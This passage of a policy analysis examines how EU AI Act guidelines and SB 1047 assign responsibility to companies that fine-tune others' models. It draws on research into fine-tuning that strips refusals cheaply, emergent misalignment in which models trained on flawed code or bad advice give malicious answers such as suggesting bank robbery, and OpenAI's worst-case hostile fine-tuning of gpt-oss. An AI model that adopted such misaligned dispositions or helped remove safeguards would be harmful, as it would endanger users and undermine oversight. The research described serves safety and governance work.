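The European Commission's first proposal, an April draft, set fixed compute thresholds. A modifier would have taken on ordinary provider duties at roughly 3 × 10²¹ FLOP of fine-tuning compute, whatever the size of the original model. That is enough to fine-tune a trillion-parameter model like A's on 500 million tokens, at a cost of about $5,000, or an 8-billion-parameter model on more than 60 billion tokens. If the original model already posed systemic risk, a modifier who used more than roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would also have taken on systemic-risk duties.

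| Training run on A's model | April 2025 draft | July 2025, A's compute known | July 2025, A's compute unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, $100 (B) | Not a provider | Not a provider | Not a provider |
| 10²³ FLOP, $170,000 | Provider, ordinary duties | Not a provider | Not a provider |
| 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, $67 million (C) | Provider, systemic-risk duties too | Not a provider | Provider, systemic-risk duties too |
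| 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, $250 million | Provider, systemic-risk duties too | Provider, systemic-risk duties too | Provider, systemic-risk duties too |

The draft also contained a test that added the compute used for the original model to the compute used for the modification. If the original model was below 10²⁵ FLOP but the sum exceeded it, the modifier would have taken on systemic-risk duties, provided it knew the original model's compute or could reasonably be expected to know it. The Commission reasoned that nobody else would have assessed the systemic risk, since the original model had been below the threshold. Hacker and Holweg supported the test because it would have stopped companies from avoiding the duties by dividing up a model's development. The Commission dropped the test from the July guidelines without giving a reason.

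Without it, several companies can together build a very large model while none of them becomes a provider. Take a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One company adds 2 × 10²⁴, a second adds 2.5 × 10²⁴ to the result, and a third adds 2.5 × 10²⁴ more. The final version has had 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training. None of the three used as much as a third of the compute behind the original, or behind the version it started from. Under the April draft, the first company would have had systemic-risk duties if it knew the original's total, because its run took the sum to 1.1 × 10²⁵. If each company in a chain adds just under a third of the running total, the compute after *n* companies approaches

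C₀ × (4/3)ⁿ,

which is more than double the original after three companies and about thirteen times the original after nine.

Under the July annex, the European Commission also counts the compute used to produce any weights a developer starts from, so the final model in the chain is over 10²⁵ FLOP and the Act presumes that it poses systemic risk. The resulting duties belong to the model's provider, but it's unclear who that is. The Commission could reasonably argue that the first company became the provider, because the one-third criterion is only indicative and pushing a model past 10²⁵ FLOP significantly changes its systemic risk. This would surprise a company that had checked its compute and found it well below the one-third threshold.

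Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines also leave open whether one company's successive modifications to a model count together toward the one-third threshold. The law firm advises companies to track their modifications in case the total crosses the threshold.

### Who answers for a model below the line

According to the European Commission's FAQ, modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". The great majority of modified models, including B's and C's, therefore fall below the one-third threshold, and the guidelines don't settle who is responsible for them.

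Lawyers at Orrick infer that the original provider remains responsible for changes below the one-third line, even those it didn't make, since the Commission hasn't indicated otherwise. They argue that fine-tuning on new data can give a model different biases and risks, so the Act's transparency rules would fail if nobody updated the documentation. The Commission's explanation of the one-third line gives their inference some support. If responsibility for systemic risk moves to the modifier above a third because the original provider can't foresee the effects of so large a change, then presumably the original provider can foresee the effects of smaller changes and should plan for them.

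But other parts of the guidelines count against Orrick's inference. A provider's duties last for the whole lifecycle of its model, but the European Commission counts only development by the provider or on its behalf as part of that lifecycle, and says "different considerations apply if another actor modifies the model". So B's version isn't a later stage of A's model. A also isn't the provider of B's version under the Act, because it didn't develop that version or put it on the market. Orrick itself notes that the Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the original provider anything.

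Both sides are partly right, because they are mostly talking about different duties. A can't document a model it has never seen, but before release it can test how its own model behaves after someone fine-tunes away its refusals. The Act's definition of systemic risk also includes reasonably foreseeable effects that spread along the value chain. The most plausible reading is that when A assesses its own model, it has to consider what people like B might do, but it doesn't become the provider of every version they make. On that reading, nobody has to document B's version, and nobody has to report the harm it does unless the Commission decides that A's model indirectly led to it.

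Orrick makes an exception for a modified model that the modifier sells under its own name or trademark. It bases this on the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules. Hacker and Holweg reach a similar result by analogy with the Act's rule on rebranded high-risk systems. In their example, a firm that calls its version of GPT-4 "PromptCompany-GPT" becomes the provider of the model, while a firm that chooses a fantasy name such as "UnicornGPT" does not, because that name doesn't suggest a stake in the model's development. Applied broadly, the exception could leave the rule with little effect, since companies that sell a modified model usually want their own name on it. The exception is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's position that a modifier becomes a provider only if the change is significant.

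Orrick advises original providers to protect themselves by contract. A licence could require customers to report modifications, submit to audits and reimburse any fine that their breach causes. This may work when A negotiates with each customer, but it will do little for A when anyone can download the weights. Such terms could also harm providers of smaller open models. The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, but a provider loses the exemption if its licence restricts modification, apart from proportionate restrictions for safety. A doesn't face this risk, because the exemption isn't available for systemic-risk models.

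### Compute plus consequence scanning

Hacker and Holweg think compute is the wrong measure, because a small amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour broadly and unexpectedly, an effect known as emergent misalignment. They add that a compute test misses document retrieval, output filters and system prompts entirely. Their article responds to the April draft, although they describe its threshold as a third of the original model's compute, which is the rule the Commission adopted in July.

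One solution would be to treat every fine-tune as substantial until tests show that the model's risks haven't materially changed. Hacker and Holweg consider this faithful to the Act but too demanding for companies that lack the staff to run such tests. They propose a "compute and consequence scanning" test instead, which keeps the one-third threshold but also requires a modifier that stays below it to carry out a structured review of whom the modification could affect and how. This consequence scan is part of failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method for listing the ways a product could fail and ranking them by severity, likelihood and how easily someone would notice. If the scan reveals a major risk, the modifier becomes a provider however little compute it used.

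A modifier would take on the ordinary duties if the change significantly increased any risk that the Act is concerned with, such as discrimination or false statements about people, and systemic-risk duties only if the change affected systemic risk. Hacker and Holweg would also exempt a modification that makes one risk worse but reduces several others, as long as the reduced risks are the ones most relevant to the model's purpose.

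They apply the test to a long list of cases:

| Modification | Does the modifier become a provider? |
|---|---|
| Retrieving documents from an ordinary company archive | No |
| Retrieving documents from a nuclear oversight agency | Possibly, because the material is so sensitive |
| Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data | Generally not |
| Fine-tuning on hate speech or heavily biased data | Yes |
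| Fine-tuning on news reports, so that the model falsely accuses a real person of a crime | Yes, with ordinary duties at least |
| Training a chatbot on human feedback that omits psychological warning signs, so that it gives suicidal advice | Typically yes |
| Writing a system prompt that tells the model to deceive people | Possibly |
| Configuring a chatbot to pose as a doctor or lawyer without safeguards | Possibly |
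| Altering the weights to remove refusals | Typically yes |

The maintenance assistant that relies on an outdated manual is a harder case. A scan would show that workers could die, but Hacker and Holweg still wouldn't make the company a model provider. Evaluators would probably check the assistant's answers against the same manual and miss the error. The fault is in the choice of documents, which Hacker and Holweg leave to tort law and the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems. They would make an exception for retrieval only where the consequences could be truly catastrophic, for instance in a nuclear power plant. Severity alone therefore doesn't decide whether a company becomes a provider. A company doing its own scan would also need to judge whether model regulation is the right remedy for what it finds, which would be hard without a lawyer.

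Under this test B would very likely become a provider. Removing the safeguards of a model like A's plausibly increases systemic risk, so B would have the full set of duties after spending $100. Unlike the one-third rule, the test puts responsibility on the party that created the danger. But B might not comply. Someone who removes safeguards to cause harm won't submit a risk assessment, and a hobbyist who does it out of curiosity couldn't afford a proper one.

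The usual objection to Hacker and Holweg's test is the burden on small firms. Under the Commission's rule, a company that edits a system prompt or fine-tunes on a few thousand documents needs to do at most one calculation. Under Hacker and Holweg's test, it must run a scan every time, even if the scan almost never finds a significant change. They concede that their full compliance programme, which includes running the same tests on the base and modified models, could be prohibitive for smaller companies. They suggest a lighter version for those that mostly customise existing models, with the scan, a recognised code of conduct and template documents. They also want lawmakers to create intermediate duties, so that a company that makes a substantial modification would have to evaluate the risks in proportion to the change, without taking on all of a new provider's obligations.

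These concessions reduce the cost but expose a weakness in the test. Hacker and Holweg justify scanning partly by pointing to emergent misalignment, in which a model's behaviour changes unexpectedly. A small company is unlikely to predict such a change by reviewing its training data and thinking about who might be affected. It would have to test the modified model, which is the expense the lighter version was supposed to spare it. Scanning should work much better for dangers that are visible in the data or in the purpose of the modification, such as hate speech or the removal of refusals.

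The Commission may already be able to reach some of these cases, because the legal test is whether the change is significant, and compute is only an indicator of that. The law firm Orrick reads the guidelines as allowing other criteria to trigger provider status, and *General-purpose AI models*, from the law firm CMS, calls the one-third figure an "indicative rule of thumb". On this view, the Commission could treat B as a provider today. The Commission's FAQ makes that harder, because it describes the exceptional circumstances as "specifically" those in which a modification uses more than a third of the original compute. A company that had relied on the FAQ could fairly object to being treated as a provider below that threshold.

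### Enforcement and the 10²⁵ threshold in 2026

The one-third rule does not seem to have changed in 2026. In May, the European Commission's download page still offered only the guidelines of 18 July 2025. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has also answered questions from webinars and consultations in an FAQ. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, one section of the FAQ covers models that another actor has modified or fine-tuned.

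The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026, according to the timeline in its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. It can now demand information, evaluate models, have a model recalled from the market and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a small modifier that becomes a provider can't count on its low turnover to limit the amount. The guidelines deal only with the AI Act, and staying below the one-third threshold doesn't protect anyone from a claim for compensation.

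Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. However, the law firm Clifford Chance concludes in *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) that the rules seem to apply to a third party that significantly changes such a model after August 2025. The modifier's documentation of its changes is meant to supplement the original provider's documentation, but it could be due up to two years earlier.

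The 10²⁵ threshold matters to modifiers because it sets one of the fallback lines and determines which original models the Act presumes to pose systemic risk. The Commission can change it through secondary legislation. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10²⁶, that fallback line would rise to 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If A's total were unknown, C, at 4 × 10²⁵, would still be above the line.

A deeper disagreement concerns what level of capability the threshold should represent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the European Commission expects that level to rise over time. Hacker and Holweg argue for a largely fixed level. Otherwise, they say, GPT-4 could have lost its classification when OpenAI released GPT-4o, even though GPT-4 was no safer than before and OpenAI probably had less reason to maintain it.

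They also doubt that compute will remain a good proxy for capability, and distillation shows why. Company E trained its own model, partly on outputs from A's, so the one-third rule doesn't apply. At 2 × 10²³ FLOP, E's model is probably a general-purpose model, which gives E the ordinary duties of a provider. But the compute used to train A's model doesn't count, so E's model is at only a fiftieth of the systemic-risk threshold. Hacker and Holweg would presume that a model distilled from one above the threshold has inherited its capabilities, unless evidence shows otherwise. If A had distilled the same small model itself, the Commission would apparently treat it as part of the lifecycle of A's original model, and A's systemic-risk duties would cover it.

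## Experiments on how much a little fine-tuning changes a model

SB 1047's cutoff and the EU's one-third rule both judge how much a modification matters by the compute spent on it. Since early 2025, several groups of researchers have trained finished models a little further and measured what changed. Most of their training runs used hundreds to millions of times less compute than either rule's threshold. Some runs transformed the model's behaviour and others hardly affected it, depending mostly on what the base model had already learned.

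### Releasing a capability and adding one

Suppose developer A's model learned a good deal of dangerous virology from its training text, and A then trained it to refuse questions on the subject. B spends $100 on fine-tuning that ends the refusals. B has released a capability that the model already had from A's training. If A had kept the virology out of the training text, anyone who wanted the same answers would have had to collect the missing material and teach it to the model, which is adding a capability rather than releasing one.

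Ordinary safety training leaves many abilities in a model that further fine-tuning can release. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, describes an argument that safety fine-tuning often works as a "wrapper" that suppresses a model's abilities without removing them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They add that even a hostile fine-tuning run of thousands of steps (a step is one update of the weights) may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

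If fine-tuning releases a capability the model already had, that is a reason to hold the original developer responsible, because it put the capability there and could have found it before release by testing a copy that no longer refused. The modifier may still deserve the blame for what it did, and a court may make it pay. Responsibility falls more naturally on the modifier when fine-tuning adds a new capability, since the modifier chose and supplied the training material. The original developer could not have discovered by testing its own model what someone else would later teach it.

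Scores on a test of dangerous knowledge can separate the two. Let *S₀* be the base model's score, *S₁* the score of a copy that has only stopped refusing, and *S₂* the score of the modified model. Then

S₂ − S₀ = (S₁ − S₀) + (S₂ − S₁),

where the first bracket is what the modifier released and the second is what it added. This repairs the weakness in Hacker and Holweg's side-by-side test, which a base model could pass just by refusing. The split is only as good as the tester, though. Casper and colleagues warn of "capability overhangs", where a few training examples or longer reasoning lift a model well above its advertised level. A tester who misses the overhang will credit the modifier with something that came from the original developer.

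### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The resulting model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that it did so in 20% of samples on eight questions that Betley's team had selected, and in 6% on 48 that the team had registered in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the team presented nearly identical flawed code as material for a security course, so the model had apparently learned something from the intent behind the code.

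If each example is 500 tokens long and the model sees each one once, the training uses 3 million tokens. For A's trillion-parameter model, that would take 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and cost about $30. The EU's one-third threshold for A's model is more than 5 million times higher, and SB 1047's is more than a million times higher. On a 14-billion-parameter model, the same training would take under ten minutes on one chip. The change to the weights can also be tiny. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that researchers have produced the effect with a single adapter of the smallest possible kind.

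The effect isn't limited to code. For the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They gave each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any field made it broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

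Later work found the effect in other models and fields. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 17% to 35% after training on bad data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports 27% to 35% for models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

Misalignment is a disposition rather than a skill, but we can still ask whether the modifier introduced it. Wang and colleagues studied this in GPT-4o with a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recurring patterns. One pattern, which they named the "toxic persona", grew stronger in the misaligned versions. Amplifying it in the original GPT-4o produced misalignment without any fine-tuning, and suppressing it in the misaligned versions reduced their misalignment. They also produced emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning, where the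 model had no bad answers to copy. They took this to suggest that the training was "perhaps tapping into a representation already present in the model".

Nadaf tested that idea more directly on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one of Alibaba's open-weight models. He first located a pattern associated with reckless speakers in the untouched model. Blocking the pattern throughout a harmful fine-tune cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and injecting it into the untouched model raised them as high as 45.4%. The blocking also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so it may have worked partly by preventing the model from learning anything of that kind. The results come from a single model, but they fit with *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), where a model's internal activity before fine-tuning helped to predict how badly it would answer particular questions afterwards.

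How broadly a model changes seems to depend largely on the base model, while the trigger comes from the modifier. A garage that trained a chatbot on bad repair advice should be responsible for that advice, but it could hardly have expected the chatbot to suggest robbing a bank. Developers of base models have known about this kind of spillover since 2025 and can warn their customers. A careful modifier runs much less risk. Wang and colleagues found that training on ordinary human-written data caused broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned.

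Researchers also found that fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples was enough to reverse the misalignment caused by insecure code. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) used the same settings to misalign a model and to realign it, and each fine-tuning run fit on one chip. Misaligning a model can therefore take the same number of operations as realigning it, so a compute threshold doesn't separate the two.

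### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They produced one version that almost never refused, and others with further training in biology or hacking.

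The split between *S₁* and *S₂* helps explain why the biology version improved substantially. On a test of long written answers about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the human experts. The retrained version still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, a skill the researchers had targeted with specially made training data. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to web browsing and to the model no longer refusing. The gains from browsing are hard to attribute to either developer, because the base model could already use a browser, further training made it better at this, and the facts came from the web.

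Fine-tuning had almost no withheld hacking ability to release, because the original model never refused the test exercises. Training on 264 practice challenges raised its score on professional-level ones only within the margin of error. In simulated company networks, every version scored zero unless it received hints. The model failed mostly because it managed its time poorly, used tools clumsily and gave up too soon, and more training on hacking did little to fix these problems.

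Overall, the retrained models scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach "High" capability in either field even after this training. For biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

OpenAI did not publish how much compute the hostile training used, but the imagined budget can be compared with the cost of the original run. OpenAI says training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours, which would cost $6.3 million at $3 an hour. A million dollars would buy 16% of that compute, and about $2.1 million would take the attacker to the EU's one-third threshold, provided the chips worked equally efficiently in both runs. (SB 1047 would not have covered the model at all, because its training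 used far less than 10²⁶ FLOP.) An attacker who spent $3 million on specialist training for a small gain would therefore become a provider under the EU rule, while one who only removed the refusals would spend far less and not become a provider, even though removing them accounted for much of the increase in danger.

The study is good evidence that adding skill to a well-trained model is hard, even with money and expertise. It is weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could do with other material. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and that they did not try adding back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. The finding that gpt-oss stayed below "High" is also weak evidence about stronger models released since. In August 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning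 tests before release.

### Deep Ignorance

If most of the danger lies in what the base model already knows, the original developer should be able to reduce it by teaching the model less. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered text. For others, they removed documents related to biological threats, using a list of keywords and, in one version, a small classifier. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents from the main training set. Filtering used less than 1% of the training compute and did not measurably harm the models' other abilities.

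The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of scientific text of the kind they had removed. The filtered models put up substantial resistance throughout, over 10,000 steps. Models protected by other methods, applied after the main training, typically gave way within a few hundred steps. With the usual estimate of 6 operations per parameter per token, the original training and the attack come to

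6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²² FLOP

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3.05 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

The attack therefore used 0.06% of the original compute. It took about 17 hours on two chips, roughly the 34 chip-hours that B's hypothetical run needed. An attacker could train 600 times longer before reaching one third of the original compute, and the experiment doesn't show at what point in that range the filtered knowledge would return.

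In another test, which comes close to a direct check for released capability, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text that taught them almost nothing about biological threats. Unfiltered models that the researchers had trained to suppress such knowledge soon began answering the biology questions again. The new text didn't supply the answers, so the models must have retained them despite the suppression training. The filtered models did not improve. A regulator could use a test like this to find out whether a modified model's knowledge came from the original developer or from whoever modified it.

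The researchers point out that more compute would have cost the attacker little, since anyone able to run 100 steps can run thousands. They expect the real obstacle to be getting good training data, and note that the makers of the biology test they used reported spending over $200,000 on that project's datasets and tests. If they are right, a company that adds a dangerous capability will have spent its money on experts and documents, and its compute bill will be little evidence of what it did.

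Filtering leaves a large gap, however, because a filtered model can still read and reason. It answered well when the researchers gave it a relevant passage. Extra training to suppress such answers helped, but no defence stopped an attacker who combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. A modifier who supplies documents adds the knowledge without using any training compute, and A has supplied the general intelligence that makes the knowledge useful.

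Filtering training data also seems to work for facts but not for dispositions. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, which a developer can remove, while toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests does not depend on any particular facts. If so, it is fair to ask A why it left the virology documents in, but A may have no comparable way to remove the persona behind emergent misalignment.

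*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested removing individual words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents, with medicine standing in for a dangerous subject. The largest filtered model, at 1.8 billion parameters, did no better on medical text than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Retraining it to the unfiltered level took 13 times as many tokens as retraining a model that had learned medicine and then gone through "unlearning", a process meant to erase knowledge from a finished model. But as the models grew, the retraining needed to recover the knowledge became a smaller share of the original compute. If that trend holds for models thousands of times larger, a cutoff set at a fixed proportion of the original compute, such as the one-third rule, will become more lenient as models grow.

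Filtering training data can also fail. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, studied a model trained on genetic sequences, whose developers had left a hazardous category out of the training data. Brief fine-tuning restored much of the missing ability on sequences closely related to the fine-tuning data, but far less on distantly related ones. They also found signs that the model had absorbed some of the excluded knowledge indirectly. Casper and colleagues conclude from the work so far that removing a whole scientific field gives more lasting protection than removing a narrow topic.

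### How well the compute lines hold up

Defenders of a compute threshold argue that companies can check it easily, that they know before training whether they will cross it, and that it mainly misclassifies models close to it. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), compute was also the most concrete of the EU Act's criteria for systemic risk, and a company that modifies a model and wants legal certainty will value that concreteness too.

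The experiments support the point about certainty, because measured behaviour is an unreliable standard. Betley and colleagues' model was misaligned 20% of the time on one set of questions and 6% on another, so a regulator with a 10% limit could have passed or failed the same model depending on the questions used. When Nadaf repeated the code experiment on his smaller model, the insecure code produced misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time and the supposedly harmless educational version 4.5% to 8.0%, roughly the reverse of the original finding. A company would also not know how its model measured up until after training.

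*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, discusses how to tell when a modified model has become a different one. The framework can compare the two models' abilities or individual answers directly or, failing that, use proxies such as compute and the amount of data. The European Commission (2025) says the series that includes the study informed its guidelines, which use compute rather than a behavioural comparison.

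The claim that the line errs mainly at the edges does much worse.

| Fine-tuning | Compute | Share of original | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 bad examples, on A's model | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 0.000006% | Broad misalignment, if A's model behaves like GPT-4o |
| Attack on the Deep Ignorance models | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 0.06% | Filtered models largely resist |
| Hostile training of gpt-oss, at the assumed budget | 6 × 10²³ FLOP or more | 16% or more | Refusals end, little new skill |

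Training on the bad examples would use about one ten-thousandth of the share of compute that the Deep Ignorance attack used, but it would probably change the model's conduct far more. Moving the cutoff anywhere between a quarter and a third would not fix an error of that size. Compute can also overstate the risk. A company that trained A's model on 17 trillion tokens of harmless text in new languages would cross the EU's line without making the model noticeably more dangerous.

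A compute threshold is more defensible as a rough guide to where a dangerous capability came from. In the gpt-oss and Deep Ignorance experiments, small or moderate fine-tuning runs easily brought out knowledge a model already had but struggled to add new knowledge. If that is the usual pattern, a lightly modified model's capabilities are mostly the original developer's work, however badly the modified model behaves. SB 1047 was meant to follow this logic, while the EU's rule leaves it unclear who is responsible when a small amount of fine-tuning unlocks a dangerous capability.

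Even SB 1047's line would have held the wrong party responsible for capabilities that modifiers can add cheaply. If a company had spent $200,000 on expert documents and $100 on training, or had just given A's model the documents to read, A would have remained responsible for the result even though the company supplied the decisive knowledge. Nobody has yet measured how often that happens outside a laboratory.

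## Cursor's Composer 2 and the problem of showing where a model came from

Rules that divide responsibility between an original developer and a modifier work only if people can find out which base model the modifier used. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor released a model without naming its base, and outsiders learned the name because of an oversight in Cursor's software. Nobody has claimed that the model caused harm, but the case shows how hard it can be to establish a model's origin, even when the modifier is a well-known company that had permission to use the base.

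### How the base model became known

Cursor, whose parent company is Anysphere, makes an AI code editor. It presented its new model, Composer 2, as its own "frontier-level coding intelligence". According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a developer who posts as Fynn identified the base model within hours. Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a proxy, a program that relays and displays the data passing between an application and the internet. One request contained the model's internal name, which ended in "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and "rl" stands for reinforcement learning. Cursor's previous model had blocked such interception, and the company soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well.

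Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, confirmed the connection the same day. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that Aman Sanger, a co-founder, admitted "it was a miss to not mention the Kimi base". Sanger had earlier told Bloomberg that Cursor trained the model only on code. That could only have been true of Cursor's own training, because Moonshot had trained the base on general text and images.

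Moonshot congratulated Cursor. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, it said Cursor was using the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an "authorized commercial partnership". Later in March, Cursor published a technical report that named Kimi K2.5. In May, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* named the same base model at launch.

Moonshot had released Kimi K2.5 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify the work, but it added one condition. A commercial product that uses the model or a derivative must "prominently display" the name Kimi K2.5 if it has more than 100 million monthly users or earns more than $20 million a month. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, traces this condition to the release of Kimi K2 in July 2025. In November 2025, Cursor had announced annualised revenue of over $1 billion, which is more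 than $80 million a month and well above the limit. VentureBeat doubted that Cursor had met the condition. But the agreement through Fireworks may have had different terms, and neither company published it.

The licence also supplies the model "as is" and disclaims liability for damages. The disclaimer might prevent Cursor from suing Moonshot over a defect, but a stranger harmed by Composer 2 would never have agreed to it.

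### How much of the training was Cursor's

Robinson said that roughly a quarter of the compute used to build Composer 2 came from the Kimi base and the rest from Cursor's training. (The Decoder describes the quarter as a share of pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, but VentureBeat's account refers to total compute.) Cursor has since published a similar figure for Composer 2.5, saying that 85% of its compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning. If *s* is the base's share of the total, the ratio of the modifier's compute to the original compute is

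M / C₀ = (1 − s) / s = 0.75 / 0.25 = 3.

That is nine times the EU's one-third threshold. Robinson's figure could be far off without changing the result, because Cursor would exceed the threshold as long as the base's share was below 75%.

A fixed threshold requires an actual number of operations, which the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) does not give. It can be estimated from the base. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) says that the model uses 32 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters for each token. Moonshot trained its predecessor, Kimi K2, on 15 trillion tokens and then continued training on about 15 trillion more. The usual formula gives

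6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

for the base, and three times that, or 1.7 × 10²⁵, for Cursor's part of Composer 2.

| | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Base's share of total compute | About 25% | 15% |
| Cursor's compute relative to the base's | 3 times | 5.7 times |
| Cursor's compute, estimated | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Above one third of the original? | Yes | Yes |
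| Above 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP? | No | Yes, narrowly |

The answers in the last row could easily change. The estimate of the base model's compute leaves out Moonshot's reinforcement learning. If the base took 1.75 times as much compute as estimated, Composer 2 would cross the fixed threshold too. If the estimate were 10% too high, Composer 2.5 would fall below it. Cursor also hasn't explained how it calculated the shares. It trained with low-precision numbers, which let a chip do more operations per hour, so a share of chip-hours would differ from a share of operations. It is also unclear whether Cursor counted the computation its model used to attempt practice tasks during reinforcement learning.

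SB 1047 would not have applied to either model, because its fixed threshold covered only modifications of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The EU's rule makes Cursor the likely provider of Composer 2 in Europe, if a model specialised in code still counts as general-purpose. Sanger said Composer 2 "won't be able to write poems". The two parts add up to about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would put Composer 2 above the EU's systemic-risk threshold even though the base, on this estimate, was below it.

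Cursor's training changed the model a good deal, though how much depends on the test. On CursorBench, Cursor's own set of programming tasks, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. On the public test SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored 73.7. Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 when Cursor ran it, but Moonshot reports 73.0 using its own software, only 0.7 points below Composer 2. Part of the gain Cursor measured may come from training the model to work with Cursor's tools.

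The *Composer 2 Technical Report* contains some evidence that the training added skills as well as bringing out ones the model already had. The researchers gave the model several attempts at each task and measured how often at least one succeeded. Both that rate and the average score rose during reinforcement learning. If the model had only become more reliable at solutions it could already find, the average should have risen much more than the rate of at least one success.

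### Why more companies may do this

From 2018 to 2023, most progress came from larger pretraining runs. OpenAI increased pretraining about a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Developers then turned to reinforcement learning on already pretrained models. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base, GPT-4o. OpenAI's newer flagship, GPT-5, took less total training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*.

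Companies still differ widely in how much of their compute they use after pretraining. DeepSeek reported in December 2025 that later training for its V3.2 model had used more than 10% as much compute as pretraining. A company that used the same proportion on another developer's base model would stay well below the EU's one-third threshold. At Cursor, later training accounted for about 75% of total compute in March 2026 and 85% in May. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) says that reinforcement learning for an earlier model, Composer 1.5, had already used more compute than pretraining its base.

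This approach suits a company that has a product but can't afford to pretrain a large model. Reinforcement learning needs realistic tasks and a way to score the results, and a company like Cursor can get both from its own business. A free base model saves it the cost of pretraining. As a result, more modifiers could cross the one-third threshold.

Cursor may stop building on Chinese open-weight models. In May it said it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, and Cursor told two US House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models (Faisal, 2026, *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*). Such political pressure could also give other companies a stronger reason to hide that their models are built on Chinese ones.

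### Family trees that depend on honesty

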